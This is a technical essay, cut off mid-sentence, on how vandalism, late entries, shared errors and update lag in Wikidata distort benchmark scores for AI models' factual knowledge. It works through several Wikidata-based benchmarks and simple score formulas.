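In 2017 a vandal changed Bulgaria's national anthem in Wikidata to the hit song "Despacito", and iPhone users who asked for the anthem were given that answer. An evaluator who queried Wikidata for the anthem while the false value was in place would have marked correct answers wrong. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025) describes the incident and presents a program to detect such edits.

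*Towards Vandalism Detection in Knowledge Bases* (Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues, 2015) has the best count of vandalism on Wikidata, though it is old. It covers all 24 million manual edits made up to November 2014. Administrators and other trusted users had reversed 103,205 of them with "rollback", a button reserved mainly for vandalism. A reviewer read 1,000 of these and judged 86% to be vandalism. Other editors had undone a further 64,820 edits, about 62% of which were vandalism. These rates imply about 129,000 acts of vandalism, or one in every 190 manual edits.

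The researchers also examined 1,000 edits that nobody had reversed and found that 11 were vandalism. If that rate holds for all unreversed edits, about 260,000 more were vandalism, twice as many as editors had caught. Because the sample contained only 11 cases, the real number could be half or nearly double this estimate. Later editors may also have corrected some of the damage through ordinary edits.

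The most vandalised item in the database was Cristiano Ronaldo, with 47 cases, followed by Lionel Messi and the band One Direction with 43 each. An evaluator therefore can't assume that popular items are safe, which matters because tests built on Wikidata usually cover famous people. However, 57% of the vandalism was in names, descriptions and aliases. Such vandalism doesn't change a reference answer's identifier, but it can add a false alias to the list of acceptable answers.

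Vandalism does more harm the longer it lasts. *Study of vandalism survival times* (Cobb, 2009) found that editors of the English Wikipedia corrected half of all vandalism within four minutes, while some subtle cases survived for months or years. Wikidata has no comparable published figure. Staff on Wikimedia Phabricator plotted how quickly Wikidata editors reverse edits, but wanted more analysis before discussing the results publicly.

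False values that last a long time matter most. If all 47 attacks on Ronaldo's item had lasted four minutes each, the item would have been wrong for about three hours in two years, and an evaluator would almost never have noticed. A single false value that survived for two months would have been present for 8% of those two years. A plausible wrong date is therefore more dangerous to a test than an obvious joke like "Despacito".

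Wikidata receives about ten edits a second, too many for people to read. A program by Trokhymovych and colleagues turns each change to a name or statement into a short text and gives it to a language model that covers about 100 languages. A second program combines the result with information about the editor and estimates how likely other people are to reverse the edit. To catch 99% of the edits that were later reversed, volunteers would have to read 29% of all manual edits, which is still a lot but down from 55% under the system then in use. The researchers wanted more tests with editors before Wikidata adopted the new system.

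A program that learns from reversed edits won't learn much about manipulation that nobody has noticed, since it counts unnoticed edits as good. This is a particular problem with edits by interested parties, such as a company that wants to look older or a politician who wants a better degree. They have a reason to manipulate Wikidata because search engines and voice assistants use it. Such an edit comes from a registered account, has the right format and may have a reference. Heindorf and colleagues found that 86% of vandalism came from unregistered users, but that registered vandals were the ones who concentrated on statements and links to Wikipedia articles. None of the studies discussed here measured how common self-interested editing is.

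Editors with a stake in a fact can help evaluators, for example when a press officer enters a new chief executive on the day of the appointment. The greater worry is that an AI developer could edit the values used to score its own system. This is unlikely, because Wikidata keeps a public record of every edit and the company would risk a lot for a slightly higher score. Evaluators can still guard against it by keeping the questions secret until they have stored the values, and by checking any value that changed shortly before the test.

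### Errors that a model and Wikidata share

Marking against Wikidata wrongly assumes that the model and the database make their mistakes independently. Models learn from Wikipedia and often from Wikidata too, and the two projects copy from each other. In one case, a bot copied the genre "autobiographical novel" for Elie Wiesel's *Night* from the Italian Wikipedia into Wikidata. The label then appeared in the English article, where an editor had left the genre field empty on purpose because scholars disagree about it. A model trained on any of these pages could repeat the label, and a test based on Wikidata would mark it correct.

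AI-written text can introduce the same error into Wikidata and the models evaluated against it. Someone may use a model to draft a Wikipedia article that contains a false date, a bot may copy the date into Wikidata, and a later model may learn it from both. Editors also cite websites written with the help of language models, so even an outside source may not be independent.

Nobody appears to have measured how many of Wikidata's values began as a model's output, or how often models repeat mistakes that came from Wikidata. The second is fairly easy to test. An evaluator could collect values that editors have recently corrected, question models trained before the corrections about those facts, and compare how often they give the old false value with how often they give some other wrong answer of the same type. A model that gives Wikidata's mistake far more often than other wrong answers probably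 learned it from Wikidata or from the source Wikidata used.

### The highest score a perfect model can get

If a share $e$ of the reference answers is wrong at random, a model that knows every fact will disagree with Wikidata on exactly those facts, so its score is

$$\text{score} = 1 - e$$

With errors in 3% of the values, a perfect model scores 97%. For other models, let $a$ be the share of correct answers on the facts that Wikidata has right, and $s$ the share of Wikidata's wrong values that the model repeats. Then

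$$\text{score} = a(1 - e) + es$$

If the model never repeats Wikidata's mistakes, $s$ is 0 and the score is $a(1-e)$. Random errors then slightly shrink the gap between two models' scores but don't change their order. When $e$ is 3%, models that are right 95% and 50% of the time score 92.2% and 48.5%, so the gap shrinks from 45 points to 43.7.

Shared errors can change the order. Suppose a test has 500 facts and Wikidata is wrong about 20 of them, so $e$ is 4%:

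| Model | Really right | Matches with Wikidata | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows every fact | 500 (100%) | 480 | 96.0% |
| Repeats every Wikidata value | 480 (96%) | 500 | 100.0% |
| A: repeats none of the 20 errors | 400 (80%) | 384 | 76.8% |
| B: repeats 10 of the 20 errors | 390 (78%) | 394 | 78.8% |

Models A and B are equally accurate on the 480 facts that Wikidata has right. On the other 20, A gets 16 right and B gets 6. A is therefore two points more accurate overall, but it scores two points lower when graded against Wikidata. A score above $1-e$, where $e$ is the share of facts Wikidata has wrong, should also make an evaluator suspicious, because a model can reach it only by sharing some of Wikidata's errors.

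To estimate the damage, evaluators tend to look at the answers that Wikidata marked wrong. That finds the cases where the model was right, but misses the errors that both share. Suppose a model matches 930 of 1,000 values. A person checks the 70 mismatches against official sources and finds that the model was right in 25 of them, which would raise the score from 93.0% to 95.5%. The person then checks 100 of the 930 matches, chosen at random, and finds one where the model and Wikidata are both wrong. That implies about nine such cases among all 930, so a better estimate is

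$$\frac{930 + 25 - 9}{1000} = 94.6\%$$

One error in 100 is a very rough basis for the nine, and a larger sample would help.

Real errors aren't spread at random either. A bot that misreads one column of a table can put the same kind of mistake into hundreds of items. If 30 of a test's 200 questions draw on those items, the mistakes could lower an AI system's score by up to 15 percentage points. Sorting the mismatches by property and by the account that entered the value can show whether they share a source. If most of them come from one bot, the evaluator can correct or remove the affected items and mark the stored answers again.

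## Separating changes in the world from changes in the database

When an editor corrects a wrong value, Wikidata changes although nothing in the world has. This is a problem for tests that take the statements found only in the later of two snapshots and turn them into questions about recent events. Building tests this way takes few resources and little human help, but a statement that is new to Wikidata may describe something old.

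For example, Cristiano Ronaldo moved to Juventus in 2018, and an editor added the club to his Wikidata item. That year editors also added a missing statement naming his father and changed his height from 185 cm to 185.4 cm. Comparing snapshots from before and after that year returns all three as new statements, but only the move to Juventus was a new fact. His father's identity was an old fact entered late, and the height change was a correction.

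A model whose training data ended in 2017 couldn't have learned about Juventus, but it could have learned the father's name from older text. Mixing the two kinds of fact can make a score misleading in two ways. Suppose 100 questions are meant to cover events after a model's cutoff, but 80 of them concern old facts. If the model gets none of the new facts and 40% of the old ones right, it scores 32% and seems to have information about events after its training. If the old facts are obscure and it gets only 5% of them right, it scores 4%. A reader would then think the model failed because the questions were about recent events, when it failed mostly because the old facts were obscure.

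### What editors changed on footballers' items

Shrinivasan and Razniewski measured how common each kind of change is. They counted a property as changed if its values or their dates differed between two snapshots. By that definition, Ronaldo's 42 properties changed 27 times in 2018. They read all 27 changes and classified 2 as real changes, 10 as late entries and 15 as corrections.

They then took 2,533 Premier League footballers and found 4,429 changes during 2020. They chose four properties, sampled 50 changes for each, and labelled them by hand:

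| Property | Real change | Old fact entered late | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of sports team | 17% | 47% | 35% |
| Award received | 15% | 58% | 26% |
| Participated in | 2% | 67% | 31% |
| Country for sport | 0% | 76% | 24% |
| All four | 9% | 62% | 29% |

Even for sports teams, which footballers change often, only about one edit in six recorded a real change.

The 9% is the plain average of the four rows, so it doesn't reflect how often editors change each property. It is also based on about 17 real changes among 200, so with sampling error the true share could be anywhere from 5% to 13%. For sports teams the range is about 9% to 30%. The published percentages can't all come from samples of exactly 50 changes, since each change would then count for 2% and every percentage would be even.

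The sample also covers only one sport, one league and one year. Twenty clubs have far fewer than 2,533 players at any one time, so many of the players had probably retired and had no more transfers for editors to record. The share of real changes could be much higher for heads of government or chief executives. The study is good evidence that real changes can be a small minority of edits, but evaluators shouldn't apply its 9% to other subjects.

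### Three rules for finding real changes

Nobody can read millions of edits, so Shrinivasan and Razniewski tested three automatic rules on the same sample. They regard corrections as easy to recognise because a correction replaces, alters or removes an existing value. The rules therefore have to separate new facts from old facts entered late.

The date rule accepts a change if the new value has a start time between the two snapshots. With $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ as the snapshot dates and $t_v$ as the start time, the condition is

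$$\tau_1 < t_v \le \tau_2$$

The completeness rule accepts a change if the item already had at least one value for the property and gained another. It relies on the partial completeness assumption that the old list was complete, so any addition must reflect a change in the world. The bulk rule treats several values added on the same day as a sign of late entry and accepts all other additions.

The last two columns apply each rule's precision and recall to 1,000 changes, 90 of them real.

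| Rule | Precision | Recall | Changes accepted | Real changes among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 83% | 87% | 94 | 78 |
| Completeness | 23% | 87% | 340 | 78 |
| Bulk | 8% | 44% | 495 | 40 |

The date rule works best. The completeness rule finds as many real changes but also selects 262 others, because the players' lists were seldom complete already. The bulk rule does no better than picking changes at random, which would find a real one about 9% of the time. The researchers suggest that a real change may prompt an editor to update several values at once.

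The date rule made no mistakes for sports teams. For awards, it made no false acceptances but missed 29% of the real changes. The sample contains so few real changes that one more miss would lower the overall recall by about six points.

The rule works only where editors enter dates. Of these footballers, 99% had at least one dated sports team. The next best coverage was 3.9%, for the number of matches played. The rule still had high recall because the undated properties hardly ever changed in the world.

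That may not be true of companies. *Tracing Organisation Evolution in Wikidata*, by Van Erp, Zhu and Provatorova, reports that 4.7% of statements about businesses have a start time and 2.6% have an end time. It cites similar figures for Wikidata as a whole. Many of those statements need no date, but the date rule would miss a new chief executive if nobody had entered a start time.

A few properties avoid this problem because their value is a date, such as the date of a company's founding or a person's death. Van Erp and colleagues examined 3,211 properties that organisations use and found 51 that express a change on their own. The other 3,160, including chief executive officer, show a change only if an item has several values from different times.

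Dates can also show that a newly added statement describes an old fact. The item for Finlayson, a Finnish textile maker still in business, has 20 statements of how many people it employed, none for a year after 1925. An editor took them from a history book published in 1932. A comparison of snapshots from before and after that edit would return all 20 statements as new, but a script could use their dates to reject them.

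### How often properties change

An evaluator who wants questions about changeable facts also has to know which properties change. Shrinivasan and Razniewski call a property unstable if it has changed at least once for 5% or more of the items of a given kind. They tried three ways of estimating which properties are unstable, using about 15 properties each for politicians, footballers, actors, companies and music groups, and compared the results with their own judgement.

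Counting past edits was a poor way to identify unstable properties, and for footballers it identified none of them. Counting how many values an item has for the property worked much better, with a precision of 80% to 86% and a recall of at least 88%. Counting only dated values never flagged a stable property, but it missed between 26% and 60% of the unstable ones. A heavily edited property may be one that editors keep correcting, so an evaluator shouldn't take edits as a sign that the facts change.

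The researchers also measured the time between changes of club. A random sample of 5,000 footballers had 20,756 recorded changes of team, about four each. In the researchers' simplified list of Ronaldo's clubs, the gaps were one, six and nine years. Players typically move every year early in their careers and every three or four years later on. A single average rate of change would therefore be wrong for most players, too low for a 20-year-old and too high for a 33-year-old.

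The researchers then trained a simple program to predict whether a footballer had changed teams between 2017 and 2020. It reached an F1 score of 83% using the words in the player's Wikipedia article, and 75% using only the player's age. The researchers scored about 80% when they made the same prediction by hand for 50 players. The program scored only 64% for the head coaches of football clubs, on a balanced test where guessing would score about 50%.

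Such a program could help an evaluator find stale values. If an article is full of words like "contract" and "sign" but Wikidata has no new club, a person should check the item. But the program was trained on labels from the date rule, so it counted undated transfers as no change.

### How LIVESEARCHBENCH turns snapshots into questions

*LIVESEARCHBENCH* (2025) is meant to test whether models can find facts that are too new to be in their training data. It is built from the differences between Wikidata snapshots from May and August 2025 and, for contrast, between snapshots from September and December 2021.

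They reduce each snapshot to a set of plain statements $(s, p, v)$. If $G_0$ is the earlier set and $G_1$ the later one, the additions and updates are

$$\Delta^{+} = G_1 \setminus G_0$$

$$\Delta^{\circ} = \{(s, p, v_1) \in G_0,\ (s, p, v_2) \in G_1 : v_1 \ne v_2\}$$

and the questions come from the two together, $\Delta = \Delta^{+} \cup \Delta^{\circ}$.

The formula for updates is too broad if taken literally. If Marie Curie has Polish and French citizenship in both snapshots, those two values satisfy the formula even though nobody has edited anything. This probably does no harm, because the program as outlined uses only the plain difference $\Delta^{+}$, which already contains every new value. But without dates, the plain difference would miss Ronaldo's return to Manchester United in 2021, because the statement is the same as the one for his first spell there.

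The next step filters the candidates. It excludes 31 properties that make poor questions, such as image and official website. It also drops items with incomplete data, too few names in other languages or a highly ambiguous name, and removes duplicates and deprecated or contradictory statements.

The program turns the remaining statements into questions at three levels. A Level 1 question asks for the value of one statement, such as which country will host the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 (Brazil). A Level 2 question describes something by several conditions, as in "Which football player has played for Real Madrid, Juventus, and Al Nassr?" The program adds conditions until only one item fits. For Level 3, it makes a condition vaguer, for example by replacing Al Nassr with "a Saudi Arabian club", and adds another step.

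At every level, a SPARQL query has to return exactly one answer from the later snapshot. The program runs the check again after writing the question in ordinary language. Each period has 150 questions from level 1, 100 from level 2 and 50 from level 3, for a total of 300. Five doctoral researchers reviewed all 600 questions and confirmed that they were valid and clear.

The accuracy of two small models, averaged over several methods with and without web search, fell from 28.8% on the 2021 questions to 12.2% on the 2025 ones. (The rows in the published table average 27.3% and 11.8%, perhaps because the table omits a method.) Two larger models fell from 35.1% to 16.9%. These averages give the three levels equal weight. When weighted by the number of questions, the small models' accuracy fell from 33.6% to 13.5%.

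All four models were small and already dated in 2025, so we can learn little from their scores about current systems. The size of the fall is more interesting, because the paper attributes most of it to facts that emerged after training.

### How much of the fall could come from late entries

*LIVESEARCHBENCH* doesn't give separate scores for new facts and old facts that were entered late. The following analysis uses the paper's published figures but isn't one of its findings.

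The scores with and without retrieval are the best clue. In the retrieval condition, a program searched Google and gave the model up to three passages.

| Model | From memory, 2021 and 2025 questions | With retrieval, 2021 and 2025 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 17.0%, 3.3% | 26.7%, 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11.7%, 2.8% | 36.3%, 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0%, 6.1% | 40.3%, 22.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 20.9%, 7.0% | 52.8%, 26.6% |

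On the 2025 questions, the average fell by about 19 points with retrieval and 12 points from memory. If the questions were hard only because the models hadn't trained on the answers, retrieval should have made up much of the loss, so the answers must also have been harder to find on the web. The events may have been recent, with few pages covering them, or the subjects may have been obscure.

Let $w$ be the share of questions about facts that were really new when they entered Wikidata, and assume it is the same in both periods. Let $n$ be a model's accuracy on those questions and $l$ its accuracy on the rest. Then

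$$\text{fall} = w\,(n_{2021} - n_{2025}) + (1 - w)\,(l_{2021} - l_{2025})$$

Leaving out corrections, 9 in 71 of the footballers' edits were real changes, so $w$ would be about 13%. Even if accuracy on the new facts had dropped from 100% to zero, that would account for only 13 of the small models' 16.6 points. A more believable drop, from 40% to 5%, would account for fewer than five. But if half the questions concerned new facts, a 33-point drop on those would explain all 16.6 points.

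The footballers' 13% is probably too low for this test, which draws on the whole of Wikidata, including new items such as next year's conferences. But the filters do little to keep late entries out:

| Filter | Effect on an old fact entered late |
|---|---|
| Excluded properties | Keeps it, unless the property is one of the 31. Place of birth isn't. |
| Quality of the item | Removes some obscure subjects |
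| Deprecated, contradictory or duplicate statements | Keeps it if the statement is valid |
| Exactly one answer | Keeps it if the item had no value before |
| Start and end times | Might remove it, but the published query mentions this check only as an option |

Requiring a single answer may even favour late entries. When a footballer changes clubs, his item lists both the old club and the new one. The published query uses the short form, which returns both unless an editor has given the new club preferred rank. Without that ranking, a level 1 question about the transfer would fail the check, whereas a question about a dead painter's birthplace, first entered in July 2025, would pass.

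Both periods contain late entries, so these can explain part of the fall only if those from 2025 were harder. That is plausible because editors tend to fill the gaps for well-known subjects first, which would leave more obscure ones for 2025. The larger models scored lower on the supposedly easy level 1 questions from 2025 (18.8%) than on level 2 (21.0%), and the paper similarly attributes this to rare or newly added items. It also acknowledges that the two sets may differ in difficulty by accident.

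Late entries could therefore account for a substantial part of the fall, but the published figures aren't enough to calculate how much. Someone could find out in a few days by looking up when each of the 300 facts from 2025 became true and scoring the old and new ones separately.

### Four other ways to sort changed facts

Other benchmarks face the same problem and differ mainly in whether they use dates or Wikipedia to solve it. *TemporalWiki* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2022) used neither at first. It compared monthly snapshots from August to December 2021 and counted a statement as changed if its item previously lacked that property or had a different value for it. This produced 5.6 million changed statements in four months.

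They then kept a changed statement only if the text of the item's Wikipedia article had also changed that month and the article mentioned the value. About 10,000 statements, fewer than one in 500, met both conditions. They also removed statements with long values and limited how often any item, property or value could appear, which left 7,067 changed statements and 28,881 unchanged ones.

The Wikipedia check removes many late entries, but not those that an editor adds to both projects in the same month. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their changed statements are existing knowledge, and their results are weak evidence of this too. They took a GPT-2 model trained on Wikipedia up to August 2021 and measured its perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns a text a higher probability. Its perplexity was 365 on September's changed statements, slightly lower than the 386 on unchanged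 ones. For the later months, it was only 17% to 26% higher on the changed statements. If the changed facts had all been newer than the training data, the gap would probably have been wider, though the two sets may also differ in subject matter.

*WikiFactDiff* (Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues, 2024) makes the most use of dates. It compares Wikidata snapshots from 4 January 2021 and 27 February 2023 and uses rules to label each statement. A statement is new if it started between the two dates, obsolete if it started earlier and ended between them, and static if it started earlier and has no end time. For Ronaldo, Al Nassr is new, Juventus is obsolete and the Portuguese national team is static. His second spell at Manchester United began and ended between the snapshots, so the rules exclude it.

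If the rules can't classify one statement, the researchers discard every statement with the same item and property. They treat an item as new only if it has a creation date after January 2021, because an older thing may not have had an item before.

The result is 327,688 updates, but only a tenth of them replace one value with another. Another 47% give an existing item a property it didn't have before, and Ammar Khodja and colleagues warn that the earlier value may just have been missing. For example, a village whose first recorded population figure is for 2022 also had a population in 2020. An evaluator can use the new figure as a current reference answer, but has no old figure for recognising an outdated answer.

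The published counts imply that about three quarters of the 32,875 replacements are population figures, which leaves fewer than 9,000 for everything else, including clubs and heads of government.

*EvoWiki* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses three snapshots, from September 2021, January 2024 and May 2024, with January 2024 standing in for a model's training cutoff. It classifies a fact as stable if it stayed the same throughout, evolved if it existed in 2021 and changed later, and uncharted if it first appeared after January 2024. The benchmark has 10,264 questions, all starting from facts about people.

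The check against old Wikipedia articles is a useful addition. It keeps an evolved or uncharted fact only if the current article supports it and the previous version does not. This removes facts that an editor added to Wikidata late by copying them from an article that had included them for years, which is probably a common kind of late entry. It can't remove an old fact that had been missing from both Wikidata and Wikipedia.

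The scores suggest some of these remain. Answering from memory, Llama-3.1-8B got 31.6% of the simple stable questions right and 10.8% of the uncharted ones. It shouldn't have been able to recall any fact from after its cutoff, so the 10.8% must come from good guesses or from facts older than their label. On evolved facts, it gave the latest answer 7.0% of the time. Some evolved facts changed before January 2024, so the cutoff didn't cause all of those failures.

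*Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) introduces WikiBigEdit, by far the largest set, with 506,035 questions from eight intervals between 1 February and 1 July 2024. Many of the facts are old, although the edits are real and the paper describes them as real-world edits. One question is about which continent the Russian city of Krasnodar is in, and another is about the doctoral advisor of Omar Khayyám, who died in the 12th century.

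Dates were available for only 10,409 of the questions, or 2%. Among those, models did worse on facts from 2023 and 2024 than on earlier ones. They also did worse on names that are rare in training text, so obscurity and recency both lower scores. Thede and colleagues wanted to test ways of inserting facts into a model, and an old fact that the model lacks suits that purpose. Such facts are a problem only if someone uses the same questions to measure how well models keep up with events.

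| Benchmark | Snapshots | Size | Uses dates to sort facts | Checks against Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TemporalWiki | Monthly, August to December 2021 | 7,067 changed and 28,881 unchanged statements | No | The article changed that month and mentions the value |
| WikiFactDiff | January 2021 and February 2023 | 327,688 updates | Yes | Only that an article exists |
| EvoWiki | September 2021, January and May 2024 | 10,264 questions | No | The older article must not support a new fact |
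| WikiBigEdit | February to July 2024 | 506,035 questions | No | No |
| LIVESEARCHBENCH | September and December 2021, May and August 2025 | 600 questions | Optional | No |

For a test of recent knowledge, WikiFactDiff's dates would work well with EvoWiki's check of old articles. AntiLeakBench already combines start times with a search of Wikipedia's revision history. The evaluator could also check the old value, which normally stays in Wikidata with an end time after a real change but usually disappears or becomes deprecated after a correction. All these checks make the test smaller and skew it towards well-documented subjects.

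### Linking an edit to an event

A more direct approach is to look for the event that prompted each edit. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify Event-Driven Changes in Wikidata Entities* (Vandák and Anjomshoaa) compares an item's statements in two versions of Wikidata and lists those that editors added or removed. It then searches EventKG, Gottschalk and Demidova's database of events, for events connected with the item in the period between the two versions. It gives the change and the events to a language model, Llama 3.1, which has to name the one event that caused the change or answer that none did.

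For example, between 2019 and 2021 an editor added a statement listing Donald Trump as a participant in the Trump–Ukraine scandal. The model reasonably picked the moment when an inspector general told a congressional committee about a whistleblower's complaint.

This is a single example about one of the best-documented people in the world, and the researchers report no accuracy figure. They say the method works poorly on obscure items, where late entries are probably most common. EventKG often gives only a year for an event or no date at all, and famous people can have more events than the model can process. The researchers are considering GDELT, a database of events taken from dated news reports, but it covers only political and national events and would need heavy filtering.

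A language model may also attribute an edit to a plausible event that didn't cause it. If an editor enters a footballer's old award in the week he wins a new one, the model could easily connect the two. The 200 edits that Shrinivasan and Razniewski labelled by hand would make a good first test, because no recent event prompted 91% of them and the model should answer "none" for those.

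## How maintenance lag changes scores

Editors may record a real change only after a test has scored models against the old value. How much this distorts the scores depends on how long outdated values stay in Wikidata and how often the facts change.

### From the event to the evaluator's copy

Suppose a company replaces its chief executive on 1 March and announces the change on 3 March. An editor adds the new name to Wikidata on 20 March, and another editor puts an end time on the predecessor's statement on 5 April. The query service picks up each edit within minutes. An evaluator who refreshes a stored file of answers once a quarter fetches the new name on 1 July. For that evaluator, the delay is

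$$D = (t_{\text{report}} - t_{\text{event}}) + (t_{\text{edit}} - t_{\text{report}}) + (t_{\text{copy}} - t_{\text{edit}}) = 2 + 17 + 103 = 122 \text{ days}$$

Wikidata's editors account for only 17 days of the delay. Most of it comes from the evaluator's schedule, and rerunning the query on the day of the test removes that part.

The edit of 5 April matters mainly for queries that accept every open statement. A query that uses the short form can keep returning the old chief executive until somebody moves the preferred rank to the new one. *WiDiff* (Cortés, Ehrlinger and colleagues, 2026) found that bots make 58% of promotions to preferred rank and registered users 40%, so the delay may depend on whether a bot maintains the property. Where editors gave a reason for a preferred rank, 62% of the reasons were that the value was the most precise, and only 28% were that it was the most recent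 or currently valid.

The time between an event and its report can be very long. *How Does Knowledge Evolve in Open Knowledge Graphs?* (Polleres, Pernisch et al., 2023) gives the example of Rembrandt's *Portrait of a Young Woman*, painted in 1632. An editor added it to Wikidata in February 2020, 388 years after it was painted but soon after experts confirmed that it was authentic.

Wikidata may list a short-lived value as current only after it has stopped being true. *The Currency of Wiki Articles* uses Britain's prime minister to show how a wiki goes out of date. Liz Truss took office in early September 2022 and left 49 days later. A wiki eight weeks behind would have named her as prime minister only after Rishi Sunak had replaced her.

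### How long each stage takes

Few studies measure how long editors take to update Wikidata. The closest is *Knowledge Graphs: Detection of Outdated News*, in which Ferranti, Krickl and Nissl (2021) proposed a way to detect outdated news articles with a knowledge graph. They also analysed how quickly updates reach Wikidata and DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. The paper appeared in a conference's posters, demos and industry tracks, and it did not study test scores. Nobody seems to have followed it with a large study that measures the delay separately for chief executives and footballers, or for famous and obscure subjects.

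Cortés and colleagues have published the data needed for such a measurement. They extracted the changes to items' statements from 2.3 billion saved versions of 120.8 million items, up to June 2025. A researcher could calculate the delay by subtracting each new start time from the time of the edit that added it. The researcher would first have to remove old facts entered late, since a club membership that began in 1998 but was entered in 2020 would otherwise count as a delay of 22 years. One way to do this is to keep only statements that replaced a value the item still gave as current. The measured delay would still be too low, because the data doesn't include changes that nobody has recorded yet.

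In *How much is Wikipedia Lagging Behind News?*, Fetahu, Anand and Anand (2015) compared 1.8 million New York Times articles with the revision history of the English Wikipedia. For about 180,000 people, places, organisations and other subjects from 2001 to 2007, they measured the time between the first mention in the newspaper and the first version of the Wikipedia article. Wikipedia was more than a year behind for 57% of them, between a month and a year behind for 22%, and ahead of the newspaper for 20%.

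These figures are old and hard to reconcile. Wikipedia was behind for about 80% of subjects according to the published table, but for almost 50% according to the conclusion. Wikipedia was also new, so many subjects had no article yet, and starting an article is a different task from updating a value in an existing one.

Wikipedia covered events quickly but took longer to cover educational institutions and people who had just become newsworthy. Fetahu and colleagues cite earlier work on the 2011 Tōhoku earthquake, which had an article in the Japanese Wikipedia after six minutes and in the English one within an hour. The attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo on 7 January 2015 had an article the same day, but Corinne Rey, a cartoonist mentioned in it, got hers five days later. Wikidata could well show the same pattern, with editors recording an election result at once and the resulting changes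 of minister more slowly.

Fame probably matters even more. Cortés and colleagues selected 31 million items with at least about ten changes, excluding scholarly articles and astronomical objects. These items averaged 24 revisions each over nearly 13 years, or about two a year, though many have existed for less time. If edits came at random and the next one always corrected a stale value, the value would stay out of date for about six months. The real delay may be shorter, because a change attracts editors, or longer, because most edits have nothing to do with the fact that changed. Another 36 million items had fewer than ten changes in total, so their values could stay out of date much longer.

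*EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) provides indirect evidence of how maintenance lag may vary between kinds of fact. Models tested on values that held at various times scored an average of 80% for heads of state, 56% for companies, 43% for athletes and 26% for other organisations. The paper suggests that public sources such as Wikipedia have little detail on staff changes and transfers. The same shortage would slow Wikidata's editors, who need a source before they can update a value.

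The query service's delay is the shortest and the best documented. Wikimedia aims to keep it under ten minutes, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Create metrics for measuring WDQS/WCQS update lag*. Overload sometimes makes it much longer. Wikimedia Phabricator's *WDQS high load/lag incident 2025-11-10* (2025) records a spike of about 20 minutes on the Dallas servers only, then one of more than two hours on the servers in both Dallas and Virginia. In spring 2026 the delay was extremely long for several days, mostly on one server, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Pywikibot reports maxlag retry error*.

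Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026) explains how one of the longer delays arose. On 7 May 2026, programs that collect data in bulk overloaded Wikidata's query service. A rule for slowing down heavy users also slowed the program that delivers Wikidata's edits, so the service rejected the updates. The servers in Virginia fell behind while those in Dallas were unaffected, so the same query could return different values at the two sites. Engineers identified the last of the programs responsible on 11 May. The delay also affected editing by bots, which Wikidata slows down when the query service is too far behind.

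Some updates never reach the query service. In November 2025, it was still returning items that editors had deleted days earlier. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Multiple deleted items still available in Wikidata Query Service* (2025) reports that an engineer checked every server in Virginia and found that all of them still had one of the deleted items. Waiting longer doesn't help with a missed update, but an evaluator can avoid the problem by reading the final values directly from the items through the Linked Data Interface.

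Evaluators who use snapshots can add months to the delay. *AKEW*, a test of methods for changing individual facts in a trained model, appeared in February 2024 with facts from a September 2023 snapshot. For PAT-Questions, Meem and colleagues query Wikidata directly, but they warn that it may have occasional "refreshing delays" that leave some answers out of date, and they don't estimate how many. They schedule updates to the published file quarterly, which adds another 45 days on average for anyone who doesn't rerun the queries.

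### How many reference answers are stale

If a fact changes $r$ times a year and each change takes $D$ years to reach the evaluator, the value is wrong for about $rD$ of every year. In a large test where the changes are spread evenly over time, the share of stale values on any given day is therefore

$$s \approx rD$$

With one change every four years and a delay of 30 days, this is $0.25 \times 30/365 \approx 0.02$, or 2%. The rule overestimates when $rD$ is large, because a fact can change twice before anyone updates it. If changes come at random and the delay is always the same, the exact share is $1 - e^{-rD}$:

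| How often the fact changes | 1 day's delay | 30 days' delay | 180 days' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in four years | 0.07% | 2.0% | 11.6% |
| Once in two years | 0.14% | 4.0% | 21.9% |
| Once a year | 0.27% | 7.9% | 38.9% |

A four-day delay in the query service adds less than 0.3 percentage points to the share of facts that are out of date, if those facts change once every four years. Slow editing of obscure items can raise that share far more, although the query service's incidents are much better documented.

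When delays vary, $D$ has to be the mean delay. Suppose editors record nine changes in ten after two days and the tenth after 300 days. The median delay is two days, but the mean is $0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 300 = 31.8$ days. For facts that change once in four years, the stale share is again about 2%, and nearly all of it comes from the few changes that editors recorded late.

The date of the test also matters if many facts change together. Suppose 50 of 200 footballers change clubs on 1 July and editors enter all the moves on 31 July. The stale share averages 2% over the year, but it is 25% in July and zero in every other month. An evaluator should avoid testing claims about footballers' clubs during or just after a transfer window, or claims about ministers in the week after an election.

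### How stale values change a score

Let $c$ be a model's accuracy on the facts that aren't stale, and $o$ the share of stale facts on which it gives the old value. Wikidata still has the old value as the reference answer for the stale facts, so

$$\text{measured score} = (1 - s)\,c + s\,o$$

If $n$ is the share of stale facts on which the model gives the new, correct value, then

$$\text{true score} = (1 - s)\,c + s\,n$$

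and the difference between the two is

$$\text{measured score} - \text{true score} = s\,(o - n)$$

Lag raises the score of a model that gives old values more often than new ones, and lowers the score of a model that does the opposite. Lag harms a ranking more than random errors do, because it penalises models for having newer information.

In an example test of 2,000 facts, 100 are stale, so $s$ is 5%. A model that can search the web gets 95% of all the facts right and gives the old value for 2% of the stale ones. An older model that answers from memory gets 92% of the 1,900 facts that are not stale right. For the stale facts, it gives the old value 92% of the time and never gives the new one.

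| | Model with search | Older model |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 1,900 other facts | 1,805 | 1,748 |
| New value on the 100 stale facts | 95 | 0 |
| Old value on the 100 stale facts | 2 | 92 |
| True score | 1,900/2,000 = 95.0% | 1,748/2,000 = 87.4% |
| Measured score | 1,807/2,000 = 90.4% | 1,840/2,000 = 92.0% |

The model with search is 7.6 points more accurate but scores 1.6 points lower. Setting the two measured scores equal shows how much staleness it takes to reverse the order. If model 1 is better on the other facts and model 2 gives more old values, they tie when

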